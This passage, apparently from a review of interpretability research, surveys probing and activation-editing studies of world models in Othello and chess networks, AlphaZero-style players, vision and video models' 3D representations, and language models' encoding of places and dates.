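To find out whether Othello-GPT uses this board, Li and colleagues changed it. Suppose the probe reads a white disc on E6 and the experimenters want a black one. They hold the probe's weights fixed and adjust the activations x until the probe reports the altered board B′:

x′ = x − α ∂L(probe(x), B′)/∂x,

where L is the probe's error and α sets the size of each step. They did this at the latest move, starting in a middle layer and repeating it in every layer above, because later layers otherwise bring back information about the original board from the earlier moves.

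If N moves are legal on the altered board, the model's N top-ranked moves should be exactly those. Li and colleagues counted each wrong inclusion and each omission as an error. Over 1,000 positions, the unedited model's predictions averaged 2.68 errors against the altered boards, and the edits reduced this to 0.12. For another 1,000 altered boards that no legal game can produce, errors fell from 2.59 to 0.06. The results on impossible boards are more persuasive because the model could not have memorized the legal moves for those boards from training games.

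Li and colleagues used the same edits to find which squares a prediction depends on. They altered the squares one at a time and recorded how much the probability of the model's preferred move fell. In the model trained on random games, the squares that mattered were almost exactly those that made the move legal. In the model trained on championship games, many other squares mattered too, as one would expect if it had learned some strategy.

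### One square over two turns

*Emergent Linear Representations in World Models of Self-Supervised Sequence Models* (Nanda, Lee and Wattenberg, 2023) found that a linear probe could read the board state with 99.6% accuracy when squares were labelled mine, yours or empty instead of black, white or empty. "Mine" means the colour of the player about to move. Li and colleagues had studied the same trained model about a year earlier and concluded that its board representation was nonlinear.

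A single square shows why the old labels had failed. Suppose that the activations contain a number s, which is +1 if the disc on the square belongs to the player about to move and −1 if it belongs to the opponent. Suppose they also contain a number t, which is +1 when black is to move and −1 when white is. A disc that stays black for two turns gives the first two rows below, and one that stays white gives the last two:

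| Disc | To move | s | t | Score of a linear probe for "black" |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Black | Black | +1 | +1 | a + c + b |
| Black | White | −1 | −1 | −a − c + b |
| White | Black | −1 | +1 | −a + c + b |
| White | White | +1 | −1 | a − c + b |

The linear probe computes a·s + c·t + b, which should be positive for both black rows and negative for both white rows. But the two black scores add up to 2b, and so do the two white scores. Since 2b can't be both positive and negative, no choice of a, b and c works, even though the activations completely determine the colour. A nonlinear probe can multiply s by t, which gives +1 for black and −1 for white. If the labels are "mine" and "yours" instead, a linear probe needs only s.

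The relabelling also makes sense for the network because the rule about trapping discs is the same for both players when the board is described from the mover's side. The same weights can therefore handle both black's and white's moves.

Nanda and colleagues could now turn a disc from "yours" to "mine" in the model's representation of the board by adding the probe's "mine" direction to the activations at every layer. This left 0.10 errors per position, compared with 2.72 without an edit and 0.12 with the older method. Adding the "empty" direction to erase a disc reduced errors from 2.73 to 0.02. They also found directions for the discs that the latest move had turned over. Subtracting these directions changed the predictions less completely, reducing errors from 1.69 to 0.49.

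The original labels were all correct, but they described the board as a spectator would, which Nanda and colleagues call "projecting our preconceptions". A failed probe is therefore evidence against only one way of describing a property. In this case, the nonlinear probe succeeded where the linear one failed, which was a warning sign.

*Verification of the Implicit World Model in a Generative Model* (2026), which tests chess models with adversarial sequences of moves, still uses absolute colours to train linear probes on the final layer. A low score from such a probe would be hard to interpret. Even the relabelled probes treat every combination of square and colour as a separate direction, whereas *Tensor Product Representation Probes Reveal Shared Structure Across Linear Directions* (2026) found that these directions share structure.

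### How much the moves give away

Nanda and colleagues compared their 99.6% with about 35% on an untrained network. That baseline is too low to be useful, given that always answering "empty" would score around 53%. Garg (2026), in *How High Is 0.6?*, supplies a more demanding comparison. Garg trained classifiers on a summary of the moves that records who placed a disc on each square and how long ago, but never turns any disc over. This amounts to the board as it would look if Othello had no captures. The share of the remaining gap that a probe closes is

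(probe accuracy − accuracy without captures) / (1 − accuracy without captures).

| Labels and probe | Accuracy without captures | Probe accuracy | Share of gap closed |
|---|---|---|---|
| Black/white/empty, linear | 80% | 74% | −30% |
| Black/white/empty, nonlinear | 80% | 89% | 45% |
| Mine/theirs/empty, linear | 81% | 99% | 92% |

The linear probe for black and white did worse than a classifier that ignores captures, so its score is not evidence that the network computes them. The relabelled probe closes nearly the whole gap. Garg's nonlinear probe scored well below the 98% that earlier researchers reported, probably because it had only about 4,700 training positions per square. Estimating captures by some rule of thumb would give a higher baseline, but is unlikely to account for 99%.

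### Other models and other rules

Most of this evidence comes from one small network, but in *Revisiting the Othello World Model Hypothesis*, Yuan and Søgaard (2025) trained seven families of language model on Othello, including GPT-2, LLaMA-2, Mistral and Qwen2.5. After training on the full set of random games, every family ranked an illegal move first less than 0.1% of the time. The error rate rose to between 2.8% and 6.2% when the models had to predict two moves in a row. Pretraining on ordinary language often made the models worse at Othello.

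This replicates the behaviour well, but the evidence about internal boards is much weaker than Yuan and Søgaard suggest. They looked for a linear map from one model's activations to another's, rather than decoding each square as the earlier studies had, and found average similarities of roughly 73% to 97% on random games. The models in this comparison were trained on only 20,000 games, and those trained on random games still made an illegal move between 27% and 38% of the time. If models that break the rules so often are this similar, the similarity can't show that they represent the board accurately. They might share something simpler, such as which squares are occupied.

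In *MetaOthello*, Chawla, Hall and Lovato (2026) trained each network on a mix of ordinary Othello and a variant. In one variant, trapped discs disappear instead of changing colour, and a move is legal next to any of the player's own discs. They then edited the network's representation of the board in one game using directions from a probe trained on the other. These edits worked nearly as well as edits using a probe trained on the same game, although the two probes' directions were only moderately similar. The network therefore seems to represent boards in the same format for both games.

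Chawla and colleagues also mixed ordinary Othello with a copy in which they had scrambled the names of the squares. The probe directions for the two versions had a cosine similarity of 0.03 (0 means unrelated and 1 identical), which rose to 0.98 after the best single rotation in each layer. Rotation can make even random directions more similar, but here it brought them only to 0.68. This is good evidence that the board representation does not depend on the particular tokens.

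*Understanding the Emergence of Seemingly Useless Features in Next-Token Predictors* (2026) investigates why a model represents the board at all. It compares ordinary training with "myopic" training, in which the computation at each move gets no credit for helping with later predictions. The myopic Othello model represented the board much less well. This fits the idea that a network represents the board partly because doing so helps with later predictions, but the myopic model was also worse at the game and less stable in training, which might explain the difference by itself.

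### A board and a patchwork of rules

A programmer would implement Othello with one general routine that looks along each line from the new disc. Othello-GPT's method appears messier. Jennifer Lin and colleagues reported in 2024 that the model had learned a "bag of heuristics". *Automatically Finding Rule-Based Neurons in OthelloGPT* (Singh, Wen and colleagues, 2025) repeats one of Lin's examples, a unit in an early layer that responds when a player has just played A4 and both B4 and C4 are occupied. The unit then pushes the representation of B4, C4 and D4 towards "theirs". This rule can be wrong, because it checks neither the colours of the discs on B4 and C4 nor whether a disc of the right colour closes the line. Many such rules together can still give the right board.

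Singh and colleagues searched for rules of this kind automatically. For each unit they fitted a decision tree, a flow chart of yes-or-no questions about the board, at most four questions deep. In layer 5, the trees accounted for more than 70% of the variation in 913 of the 2,048 units they examined. To test the rules, they took a pattern that makes a certain move legal, such as a particular diagonal, and switched off the units whose trees respond to it. With the central squares excluded, the move's probability fell below a tenth of its original value in 34% of the positions where that pattern made it legal, compared with 8% of control positions, where another pattern made the same move legal. The units therefore contribute to the moves their rules describe, but other parts of the network contribute too, because in most positions the probability did not fall that far.

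Calling this a world model is compatible with describing it as a collection of local rules. The objection to the term is that such rules could produce legal moves without anything that deserves the name. But the rules that Singh and colleagues found take the state of individual squares as input, and editing the model's representation of those squares changes the moves.

The network may not always need the whole board to find legal moves, though. Nanda and colleagues recorded the earliest layer at which their probes got all 64 squares right, and the earliest layer from which the output step gave the correct legal moves. From about the middle of the game onwards, the legal moves sometimes came first, and this became more common towards the end. Few squares are empty by then, and most of them are legal moves, so a shortcut can be enough. But editing the network's representation of the board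 still worked late in the game, cutting errors from 1.99 to 0.11, so the network seems to have more than one way to find legal moves.

How much this matters depends on how the model plays in unfamiliar games. In *From States to Dynamics*, Cao, Hindupur and Ba (2026) describe a test by Vafa and colleagues of a model trained on championship games. The model accepted a move after one opening but rejected it after another that leads to the same board. When the researchers replaced even a small fraction of the model's moves with other legal ones, most of its games became invalid. Cao and colleagues infer that near-perfect legal play and near-perfect board decoding can coexist with memorised patterns.

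That inference goes a little too far. In the original study, the championship model was wrong about 5% of moves and the best probe was wrong about 9% of its squares, which is not near-perfect. Cao and colleagues themselves report that the model trained on random games did not show the same failure. It is safer to conclude that a 90% accurate board may be too poor to rely on. Separate evidence, covered in a later section, suggests that Othello models carry over sets of legal moves to new tasks more than they carry over boards.

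Cao and colleagues' own experiments examined the random-game model's mistakes. They measured the total probability the model gives to illegal moves, rather than looking only at its top choice, and found that it rises during the game, reaching 7.1% by move 58. Linear probes could separate legal from illegal moves and distinguish three kinds of illegal move: playing on an occupied square, failing to trap a line, and making a move that only the opponent could make.

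They also built a detector that needs no labelled violations. It measures how far the activations shift from one move to the next and compares the shifts before and after a given move. Its AUROC for illegal moves was about 0.68, rising to about 0.75 when they first passed the activations through a sparse autoencoder, a second network that re-expresses them as a small number of active features. Both figures are too low for the detector to be reliable on single moves.

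### Chess from written games

Random Othello games are unusually good training data because they reach many positions that sensible players would avoid. Nanda and colleagues' methods had worked poorly on the model trained on championship games, so it was unclear whether a network could learn to represent the board accurately from games between people. Karvonen (2024), in *Emergent World Models and Latent Variable Estimation in Chess-Playing Language Models*, suspected that the championship model had seen too few games. Far more chess games were available, and Karvonen used 16 million from Lichess.

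The input was ordinary chess notation, such as "1.e4 e5 2.Nf3", and the objective was to predict the next character. This notation usually gives the square a piece moves to but not the square it came from, so following a game requires some record of where the pieces are. The larger of two models, with 16 layers, made legal moves 99.8% of the time. It scored 64% against the weakest setting of Stockfish, a standard chess program, counting each draw as half a win. In a sample of 100 of its games, none matched a training game beyond the tenth turn.

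Karvonen followed the lesson from Othello and labelled pieces as belonging to the player to move or the opponent. Each square has 13 possible labels, one for each of the six kinds of piece on each side and one for empty. The best linear probe classified 99.6% of squares correctly, compared with 74.7% for a probe on an untrained network. Board representations therefore also arise outside artificial games.

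Human games, unlike random ones, also reflect differences in skill. The lists of moves did not include the players' ratings, and the model was not trained to predict them. Yet a linear probe could tell games by players rated below 1550 from games by players rated above 2050 with 90.5% accuracy. A probe on an untrained network reached 69.3%, so part of the information can be recovered from the text without training the network. A player's rating helps to predict the next move because strong and weak players choose differently in the same position.

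Karvonen tested both findings by intervention. To test the finding about the board, he took 5,000 positions, found a piece that the model was about to move in each, and edited the activations to remove that piece while leaving the text unchanged. Judged against the board without that piece, 40.5% of the model's moves were legal before the edit, largely because it kept moving the missing piece, and 92.0% were legal after it. In one example, the edit also made the model's representation of the other pawns less distinct. Searching for the best edit strength in each position separately raised the legal share to about 98%, but that search used the correct answer to decide when to stop.

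For skill, he averaged the activations over 2,000 games by strong players and subtracted the average over 2,000 games by weak ones. The difference is a "skill vector", which he could add to the model's activations as it played. The 16-layer model's results against Stockfish were:

| Start of the game | No change | Vector added | Vector subtracted |
|---|---|---|---|
| Normal | 69.6% | 72.3% | 11.9% |
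| After 20 random moves | 16.7% | 43.2% | 5.9% |

In the second row, the model played badly after 20 random moves. Karvonen suggests that this is because the model predicts what the players would do, and players who have just made 20 random moves look weak, rather than because it can't handle strange positions. The rating probe's results support this explanation, as it classified 99.4% of such games as low-skilled. Adding the vector multiplied the model's score by 2.6 without any further training, so the model already had a good part of the ability. Its representation of player skill, which it was never explicitly trained to form, controlled how much of that ability it showed.

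The newer benchmark *Chess-World-Model* (2026) uses the correct board as a training target across 10 million games. It can show which network designs track the board well, but not whether a network would learn to represent the board without being trained to.

### Networks trained to win

DeepMind's AlphaZero learned chess by playing against itself to win, without ever seeing a human game. It was given the rules and the current board, so finding the positions of the pieces in its representations would not be a discovery. Researchers have instead looked for the ideas that people use to judge a position.

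McGrath and colleagues trained probes for human chess concepts at every layer and at many points during AlphaZero's training. According to *Mixture of Masters* (2026), linear probes recovered a broad range of these concepts and showed when and where each appeared. For example, *Increasing Skill Level Recruits Deeper Attention Layers in a Frozen Chess Transformer* (2026) reports that the "bishop pair" (still having both bishops, which players count as an advantage) was clearest late in training and in the middle to late layers. AlphaZero cannot have learned this concept by imitating people.

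It is less obvious that the network learned the bishop pair in the strict sense. Counting the bishops on a board is a simple sum over the input, so a linear probe could find the bishop pair without any network. Training might still make the concept more prominent. If the concept becomes easier to read as the network improves, the network is probably giving it more weight. Concepts that depend on how pieces threaten each other are stronger evidence of learning, since no simple sum over the squares yields them.

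These probes can only find concepts that the experimenters have labels for. Schut and colleagues therefore searched AlphaZero for concepts that human players did not already have, and taught them to four grandmasters using example positions. The grandmasters became better at solving positions of the same type. This is a demanding test of whether a direction in activation space represents a meaningful concept, because people had to be able to use the concept.

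Lovering and colleagues (2022) compared probes with behavioural tests in a version of AlphaZero trained on Hex, a game in which each player tries to connect two opposite sides of the board. The behavioural tests used positions that a player can handle properly only by understanding a given concept. AlphaZero combines a network with a search through possible continuations, and the search discovered concepts before the network encoded them. For part of training, a probe of the network alone would therefore have underestimated what the whole system could do.

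Leela Chess Zero, an open chess program built on AlphaZero's method, also combines a network with a search. *The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* (2025) describes one of its networks, a 15-layer transformer that takes in the board and outputs a probability for each legal move and a forecast of the result. In normal play, the search uses these outputs to explore future positions. Jenner and colleagues found in 2024 that this network also looks ahead internally, in a single run without any search, and they identified attention components that specialise in particular pieces.

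*Tracing the Thought of a Grandmaster-level Chess-Playing Transformer* (Lin, Jin and colleagues, 2026) breaks Leela's computation into sparse pathways and finds recognisable tactical considerations in them. Its measurements indicate that the network processes these considerations in parallel.

*The Algorithm Is Not the Behavior* concludes that the learned priors of Leela's network, its general preferences for some kinds of move over others, override its look-ahead. A probe could therefore find the right continuation inside the network even when the network prefers the wrong move.

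## Vision models compared on depth, surfaces and camera position

Researchers can compute an exact Othello board by replaying the list of moves, but to probe a vision model for distances they need labels from a depth camera or another network, and both make mistakes. They have therefore relied less on the accuracy of any single probe and more on fitting the same kind of probe to many models to see which does best.

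### Training on unlabelled images

Several of these models learn from images alone. The best known are Meta's DINO models, and the recent ones train on two tasks. In the first, two versions of the network, called the student and the teacher, process several crops of one image. The student learns to match its summary of one crop to the teacher's summary of another. The teacher's weights are a running average of the student's. In the second task, the student sees the image with some patches hidden and learns to predict the activations that the teacher computes for those patches.

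Siméoni, Vo and colleagues (2025), in *DINOv3*, give the training objective for the first phase as

L = L(crops) + L(patches) + 0.1 L(spread),

where the last term keeps the features of different images from bunching together. None of the terms refers to distance. Two crops of a dog can match because both show the same fur, and the target for a hidden patch is another network's activations, not a measurement of the scene. Representing surfaces may still help to fill in a hidden patch, because floors and walls usually continue across the gap.

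### Depth, surface normals and correspondence

The depth of a pixel is the distance from the camera to the surface it shows. Geometry alone cannot determine depth from one photograph. An object of height H at distance Z appears in the image with height fH/Z, where f is the camera's focal length, so a one-metre chair two metres away looks the same as a two-metre chair four metres away. Any estimate in metres from a single image must therefore depend partly on the usual sizes of objects. The usual measure of error is the root-mean-square error, the square root of the average squared difference between predicted and true depths.

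The surface normal at a pixel is the direction at right angles to the surface there, such as upwards for a floor or sideways for a wall. The error in a predicted normal is the angle between it and the true normal.

Correspondence means finding the patches in two photographs that show the same point in space. Testing it needs no trained probe. For a patch with activations u in the first photograph, the experimenter picks the patch in the second whose activations v have the highest cosine similarity, u·v / (‖u‖‖v‖), and counts the match as correct if the chosen patch is close enough to the right point.

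### One probe for many models

El Banani, Raj and colleagues (2024) compared 26 publicly available models on depth, surfaces and camera position in *Probing the 3D Awareness of Visual Foundation Models*. They used the same type of probe and the same labels for every model, so differences in score must come from the models. If the probe were powerful enough to work out depth by itself, it would do so with any model's activations, and all the models would score about the same.

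El Banani and colleagues used a small convolutional network as their probe instead of a linear one. They argue that it is reasonable to expect categories such as cats and dogs to be linearly separable, but that nobody has shown why a vision model should represent distance that way, and that the information might be spread over several layers. Their probe combines activations from three stages of the model. For each pixel, it assigns a probability pₖ to each of 256 distances cₖ between 0 and 10 metres, and estimates the distance as Σ pₖcₖ.

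They used two main data sets for depth and normals. NYUv2 contains indoor scenes recorded with a depth camera, and NAVI contains 36 objects photographed in many poses and settings. Depth on NAVI runs from 0 at the nearest point of the object to 1 at the farthest. The appendix gives these errors for the ten models that El Banani and colleagues discuss most:

| Model | Training task | Depth, rooms (m) | Normals, rooms | Depth, objects |
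|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | Match crops, fill in patches | 0.331 | 22.4° | 0.076 |
| DeiT III | Classify images | 0.424 | 29.4° | 0.096 |
| iBOT | Match crops, fill in patches | 0.464 | 26.9° | 0.103 |
| Stable Diffusion | Generate images from text | 0.480 | 24.7° | 0.109 |
| DINO | Match crops | 0.507 | 28.4° | 0.104 |
| MiDaS | Estimate depth | 0.530 | 28.5° | 0.100 |
| SAM | Outline objects | 0.567 | 26.9° | 0.121 |
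| MAE | Fill in missing pixels | 0.660 | 30.3° | 0.157 |
| SigLIP | Match images to captions | 0.719 | 35.0° | 0.157 |
| CLIP | Match images to captions | 0.945 | 35.3° | 0.199 |

DINOv2 comes first in every column. Stable Diffusion is a close second for surface normals, but for depth it comes fourth on rooms and sixth on objects. El Banani and colleagues' description of it as a close second is therefore wrong for depth.

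MiDaS was built to estimate depth, and the version in the table is larger than most of the other models, yet five models not trained on depth had lower errors on rooms. The probe uses the activations of the model's main body and ignores the layers that normally turn them into a depth map, so a model can get a middling probe score and still perform the task well.

CLIP's training data don't seem to explain its poor result, because another CLIP model trained on LAION, the collection used for Stable Diffusion, did about as badly (an error of 0.935). A CLIP model trained on the same data with a convolutional network, ConvNeXt, instead of a transformer had an error of 0.529. A model trained to match images to captions can therefore still learn about depth. Newer models of this kind also do better. Siméoni and colleagues report an error of 0.494 for SigLIP 2 with only a linear probe, although that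 model is much larger than the ones in the table.

Across all the models, scores on the single-image tasks correlated above 0.82. El Banani and colleagues take this as a sign that the tasks measure one underlying ability. That interpretation fits the ranking of models much better than it fits individual predictions. For DINOv2 on NYUv2, errors in depth and surface normals correlated at only 0.37 across images and 0.13 across pixels. If both probes relied on one complete model of the scene, we would expect their errors to coincide more often, though errors introduced by the probes themselves also weaken the correlation.

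### The same point from another angle

The models did much worse when matching points between photographs taken from different directions. On NAVI, the last stage of DINOv2 matched 90.6% of points correctly when the views were less than 30 degrees apart, but 32.0% when they were 90 to 120 degrees apart. Stable Diffusion's best stage fell from 91.2% to 11.1%. On indoor scenes, no model matched more than 15% of points once the views differed by over 60 degrees. Some decline is unavoidable because the two photographs show less of the same surface, so the difference between DINOv2 and Stable Diffusion is more informative than the size of either drop.

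When two photographs showed chairs from very different angles, Stable Diffusion's features often matched a leg in one to the wrong leg in the other. El Banani and colleagues suggest that the features combine the kind of part with its position in the picture, so a leg on the right of one picture is matched to a leg on the right of the other, even when the chair has turned round and it is a different leg.

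*SOCO* (Dünkel, Sunagad and colleagues, 2026) tested this explanation on 100 object categories by scoring separately whether a model found the right kind of part, such as a wheel, and the right particular part, such as the front left wheel. DINOv2 found the right kind in 78.9% of cases and the right particular part in 60.4%. The angle between the views barely affected its accuracy on kinds of part, but its accuracy on particular parts fell to its lowest at 90 degrees and then rose again, because photographs from opposite sides have fewer repeated parts in common. When the models had to choose only among parts of the same kind, where guessing would score 41%, Stable Diffusion scored 76.8%, DINOv3 76.0% and DINOv2 71.9%. These models therefore represent some information about a part's position on the object, but not reliably.

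The same benchmark covers V-JEPA 2, a Meta model that learns from video by predicting the activations for hidden parts of the video. Its large version found the particular part in 31.2% of cases, against 61.4% for the large DINOv3. The newer V-JEPA 2.1 reached 53.2%.

Choosing the most similar patch is a strict test because every unit in the vector counts, including units that represent lighting or position in the picture. Dünkel and colleagues also trained a linear map on 100 image pairs and applied it before matching patches. DINOv2's score rose from 60.4% to 69.8%. The score of PIXIO, which learns by reconstructing images, rose from 37.5% to 63.3%, overtaking several models that had been ahead of it. The direct comparison had missed information that a slightly different method could find, as happened with the black-and-white labels in Othello.

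Further training can also make the features themselves more consistent. *Multi-View Foundation Models* (2025) describes a method whose matching errors stay low even at extreme angles, and *Splat and Distill* (2026) improves DINOv2 by training it to agree with 3D reconstructions.

### Depth inside an image generator

Before Stable Diffusion scored well on surfaces, *Beyond Surface Statistics* (Chen, Viégas and Wattenberg, 2023) had used a linear probe to find depth in the model's first version, which was trained without depth data. The model generates a picture by starting from random noise and removing a little of it at each step. Chen and colleagues generated 1,000 pictures, discarded unsuitable ones, and used MiDaS to estimate depth in the remaining 617. They trained probes on 246 of these and tested them on the other 371.

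At the last of 15 steps, the probe's average error was 0.47 in relative units, while the error for a network with random weights was no lower than 0.95. The probe's error was already down to 0.53 at the fifth step, when the picture still looks like noise to a person. In one picture of a hotel room, the probe showed the layout at that step, but MiDaS could not detect it in the unfinished picture until step 11.

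A linear probe was much worse at finding depth in the component that turns the network's compressed output into pixels, where the error was still 0.84 at the end. This is some evidence that depth is emergent in the sense used here. MiDaS can get depth from the finished picture, but it is a large network and so not as simple a function as a linear probe.

Chen and colleagues then edited the representation. They shifted a picture's depth map by 90 to 120 pixels horizontally and vertically, and adjusted the activations during the first three steps until the probe's output matched the shifted map. They kept the prompt and the starting noise the same. The median error between the shifted map and the depth of the new picture was 0.63, compared with 1.02 for the unedited picture. A similar edit moved the main object and raised the median overlap with the intended position from 0.46 to 0.69, where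 1 is perfect.

The researchers also edited a few more pictures by hand, adding a second object and gradually increasing its depth. The object became blurred or smaller, as a more distant object would. These results show that the model uses its depth representation when composing a picture. However, the edits are far from exact, and the researchers used MiDaS both to produce the labels and to evaluate the results, so any bias in MiDaS would affect both.

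### Video models

When a camera moves, nearby objects shift more than distant ones, which gives video information that a photograph lacks. In *How Much 3D Do Video Foundation Models Encode?*, Huang, Li and colleagues (2025) tested whether models trained on ordinary video represent a scene as a single space that stays the same while the camera moves through it.

The probe receives activations for four frames: the first of the clip and three others. It passes them through four transformer blocks, each of which mixes information first within frames and then between them. It then predicts

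- the position of every visible point, in coordinates fixed by the first camera
- the depth of every pixel
- the position and direction of each camera relative to the first.

The labels come from VGGT, a network built for 3D reconstruction. VGGT used every frame of each clip, so its labels should be more accurate than any it could produce from four frames. But the scores still measure agreement with VGGT rather than with the scene itself.

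Two models serve as reference points for the scores. DINOv2 provides the lower one because it processes each frame separately, so the probe has to infer how the frames fit together. Fast3R provides the upper one because it was trained to predict 3D points from several images, which is almost the probe's own task. Fast3R's training data included CO3Dv2, a collection of videos that circle single objects, but not DL3DV, which shows large, cluttered scenes.

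| Model | Point error, objects | Point error, scenes | Depth error, scenes | Camera score, scenes |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 (frame by frame) | 0.559 | 2.814 | 0.534 | 0.245 |
| V-JEPA | 0.439 | 1.576 | 0.613 | 0.558 |
| CogVideoX | 0.485 | 1.748 | 0.608 | 0.486 |
| Aether | 0.501 | 1.566 | 0.574 | 0.527 |
| Open-Sora 2.0 | 0.391 | 1.306 | 0.445 | 0.607 |
| WAN2.1-14B | 0.284 | 1.051 | 0.323 | 0.660 |
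| Fast3R (trained on 3D) | 0.262 | 1.379 | 0.514 | 0.637 |

Huang and colleagues rescaled every scene to a common size, so the errors have no physical unit. The camera score is the share of frame pairs for which the probe predicts both the rotation and the direction of movement to within a given tolerance, averaged over tolerances from 0 to 30 degrees.

WAN2.1-14B, a video generator with no 3D training data, came second to Fast3R on objects but beat it on scenes, with a point error of 1.051 against 1.379. However, Fast3R had not trained on the scene collection, the only one where it lost. When Huang and colleagues allowed camera angles to be off by at most 5 degrees, the two models scored almost the same on scenes (0.136 against 0.134).

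DINOv2 did better than V-JEPA on depth but much worse on points and cameras. This makes sense because depth can be estimated from a single frame, while a camera's movement can only be found by comparing frames. DINOv2 also matched patches between views of the same object very well, even though its features were the worst for reconstructing positions. Matching and reconstruction are therefore different abilities, and El Banani and colleagues' matching results don't show how well a model reconstructs positions. Huang and colleagues point out that diffusion models are at a disadvantage in matching because extracting their features involves adding noise to the input.

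Larger models were not always better. On a smaller set of object videos, WAN's point error fell by 23% from the 1.3-billion-parameter version to the 14-billion-parameter version, but CogVideoX's rose by 2% from 2 billion to 5 billion parameters. The larger WAN was also trained on additional high-quality video, so size may not be the cause of its improvement. Extra training on 3D data also had mixed effects. Aether, a version of CogVideoX with such training, mostly on large synthetic scenes, was better than CogVideoX on scenes but slightly worse on objects.

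### How much the probe supplies

DINOv2 never compares one frame with another, but the probe trained on its features still reached a camera score of 0.508 on the object videos, compared with 0.736 for WAN2.1-14B. The probe must have learned to compare the frames itself. *Multi-View Foundation Models*, which also uses a probe that combines several views, states that "the probe does not learn 3D reasoning" and only reads out what the features contain. The DINOv2 result makes this hard to accept for probes of this type.

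Huang and colleagues repeated their test on scenes with a probe half as wide. The point errors were:

| Model | Full probe | Half-width probe | Increase |
|---|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 | 2.814 | 3.344 | 19% |
| V-JEPA | 1.576 | 1.707 | 8% |
| WAN2.1-14B | 1.051 | 1.317 | 25% |
| Fast3R | 1.379 | 1.551 | 12% |

They stress that the ranking stayed the same with the smaller probe, but WAN's error rose more than the other models' did. It was 24% below Fast3R's with the full probe and 15% below with the smaller one. A comparison between models removes the probe's contribution only if the probe helps every model equally, and here it did not. The finding that WAN's features are good for 3D reconstruction still holds, but the size of its lead over Fast3R depends partly on the probe. Two probe sizes are too few to tell whether the ranking would hold with a much simpler probe.

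For depth in single images there is better evidence. Siméoni and colleagues used a linear probe on the last layer alone, and found these errors:

| Model | Rooms (NYUv2, m) | Driving scenes (KITTI, m) |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv3 | 0.309 | 2.346 |
| DINOv2 | 0.372 | 2.624 |
| Web-DINO | 0.466 | 3.158 |
| SigLIP 2 | 0.494 | 3.273 |

The linear probe's error was 0.372 on the largest version of DINOv2. El Banani and colleagues' probe got a lower error, 0.309, from a smaller version, so combining layers nonlinearly helps. Still, 0.372 is better than what their more powerful probe got from most other models. They reasonably questioned whether networks represent distance linearly, but the DINO models largely do.

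Another concern is that the video study's labels, which came from VGGT, might favour models that resemble VGGT. *Last-Layer-Centric Feature Recombination* (2026) reports that VGGT benefits substantially from DINO's trained weights. Any such bias should therefore have helped DINOv2, but DINOv2 came last on points and cameras.

### Familiar rooms and selected images

In most indoor photographs, the floor is at the bottom and close to the camera, and a probe can use such patterns to predict depth with very little information from the model. El Banani and colleagues found that the depth maps from CLIP and MAE were blurred and seemed to capture only these rough patterns. Neither they nor Huang and colleagues report results for an untrained network or a probe on raw pixels, so nobody knows exactly how accurate a probe could be using these patterns alone. CLIP's error of 0.945 metres gives a rough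 idea, because a probe on any other model could have learned the same patterns. DINOv2's error is about a third of that.

NAVI's objects are a partial check on whether the models are only using general knowledge of room layouts, since the objects appear in many poses and have no floor to rely on. CLIP's surface normals, which looked blurred but plausible for rooms, were plainly wrong for objects. DINOv2 still did best, and its depth maps showed details as fine as a toy cow's ear, which knowledge of room layouts can't explain.

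DINOv2's training data may have helped its score on NYUv2. Its developers chose many of its 142 million training images for their similarity to existing data sets, and El Banani and colleagues note that NYUv2 was one of them. The training included no depth labels, but it did include an unusual number of pictures resembling the test images. This probably doesn't explain DINOv2's lead, which was about the same on NAVI. Its error was 22% below that of the next model, DeiT III, on NYUv2 and 21% below it on NAVI.

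Selecting images may still improve depth estimates in general. Web-DINO, which learned from images not selected in this way, has higher errors than the largest DINOv2 on both rooms and driving scenes, despite having about six times as many parameters. The two models differ in other respects, so the comparison is only suggestive.

The developers of DINOv3 also used results on depth and similar tasks to decide how to train it. Siméoni and colleagues justify one change to the network partly by a reduction of 0.02 in the NYUv2 error. They also noticed that during long training runs, linear probes became steadily better at classifying whole images, but after about 200,000 steps they became worse at marking out the objects within them. To prevent this they added a term to the training objective,

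L(Gram) = ‖XXᵀ − YYᵀ‖²,

where the rows of X are the network's activations for the patches of an image, scaled to length 1, and Y holds the same for an earlier version of the network. The term keeps the similarities between patches close to what they were before the decline. It contains no labels and no distances, but Siméoni and colleagues added it because probes had shown that the features were getting worse. DINOv3's objective never asks for depth, but its developers did, each time they kept a change that improved the depth score.

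## Places, dates and described scenes in language models

A vision model receives images of the surfaces whose depth a probe estimates, but a language model receives only text. The letters of "Malmö" don't indicate that the city is in southern Sweden. If a probe can use the activations for place names to predict the coordinates of places it wasn't trained on, the model must have learned something about their locations from its training text.

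### Coordinates and dates from a name

Gurnee and Tegmark (2023), in *Language Models Represent Space and Time*, tried to extract a literal map of the world from Llama-2, a family of language models with 7 to 70 billion parameters. They ran names and newspaper headlines through the models and stored the activations at the last token in every layer. A linear probe then predicted latitude and longitude, or a date. Its weights W minimise

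‖Y − AW‖² + λ‖W‖²,

where each row of A holds the activations for one name and Y holds the true coordinates or dates. The λ term discourages large weights, which makes it harder for the probe to memorise its training examples. Three-fifths of the way through the network, the R² on unseen names was:

| Names | Number | Smallest model | Largest model |
|---|---|---|---|
| Places worldwide | 39,585 | 0.88 | 0.91 |
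| Places in the United States | 29,997 | 0.80 | 0.86 |
| Places in New York City | 19,838 | 0.22 | 0.36 |
| Historical figures (year of death) | 37,539 | 0.79 | 0.84 |
| Songs, films and books (release date) | 31,321 | 0.79 | 0.89 |
| News headlines (publication date) | 28,389 | 0.56 | 0.75 |

The fit improved steadily over the first half of the layers and then levelled off. Replacing the linear probe with a small neural network never raised R² by more than about 0.02. Asking for the latitude and longitude before giving the name made almost no difference, so the probe is not simply finding an answer that the model is about to give. But putting ten random tokens in front of the name lowered the fit.

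*Do Language Models Know the Way to Rome?* (Liétard, Abdou and Søgaard, 2021) reported much weaker results for older models such as BERT and GPT-2, which it tested on 3,527 cities. Average errors ran from 2,500 to 5,000 kilometres, enough to identify the continent but little more. Word2Vec, a method that gives each word one fixed vector based on the words that appear near it, did about as well as the language models. A linear probe's error on Word2Vec was 50% lower than with shuffled coordinates, compared with 56% lower for the large version of BERT and 36% lower for GPT-2. Gurnee and Tegmark attribute the weak results to the language models' small size, since none had more than 345 million parameters.

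### A map or a list of countries

A probe can predict latitude with a high R² even if the model doesn't represent where places are on a map. Suppose the activations contain one direction per country, with the value 1 if a place is in that country and 0 if it is not. A latitude probe could multiply the France direction by 47, the Kenya direction by 0 and so on, and add up the results. It would then give every place the latitude of its country's centre, although the model would represent only which country each place is in. The probe would have learned the countries' latitudes from its training labels.

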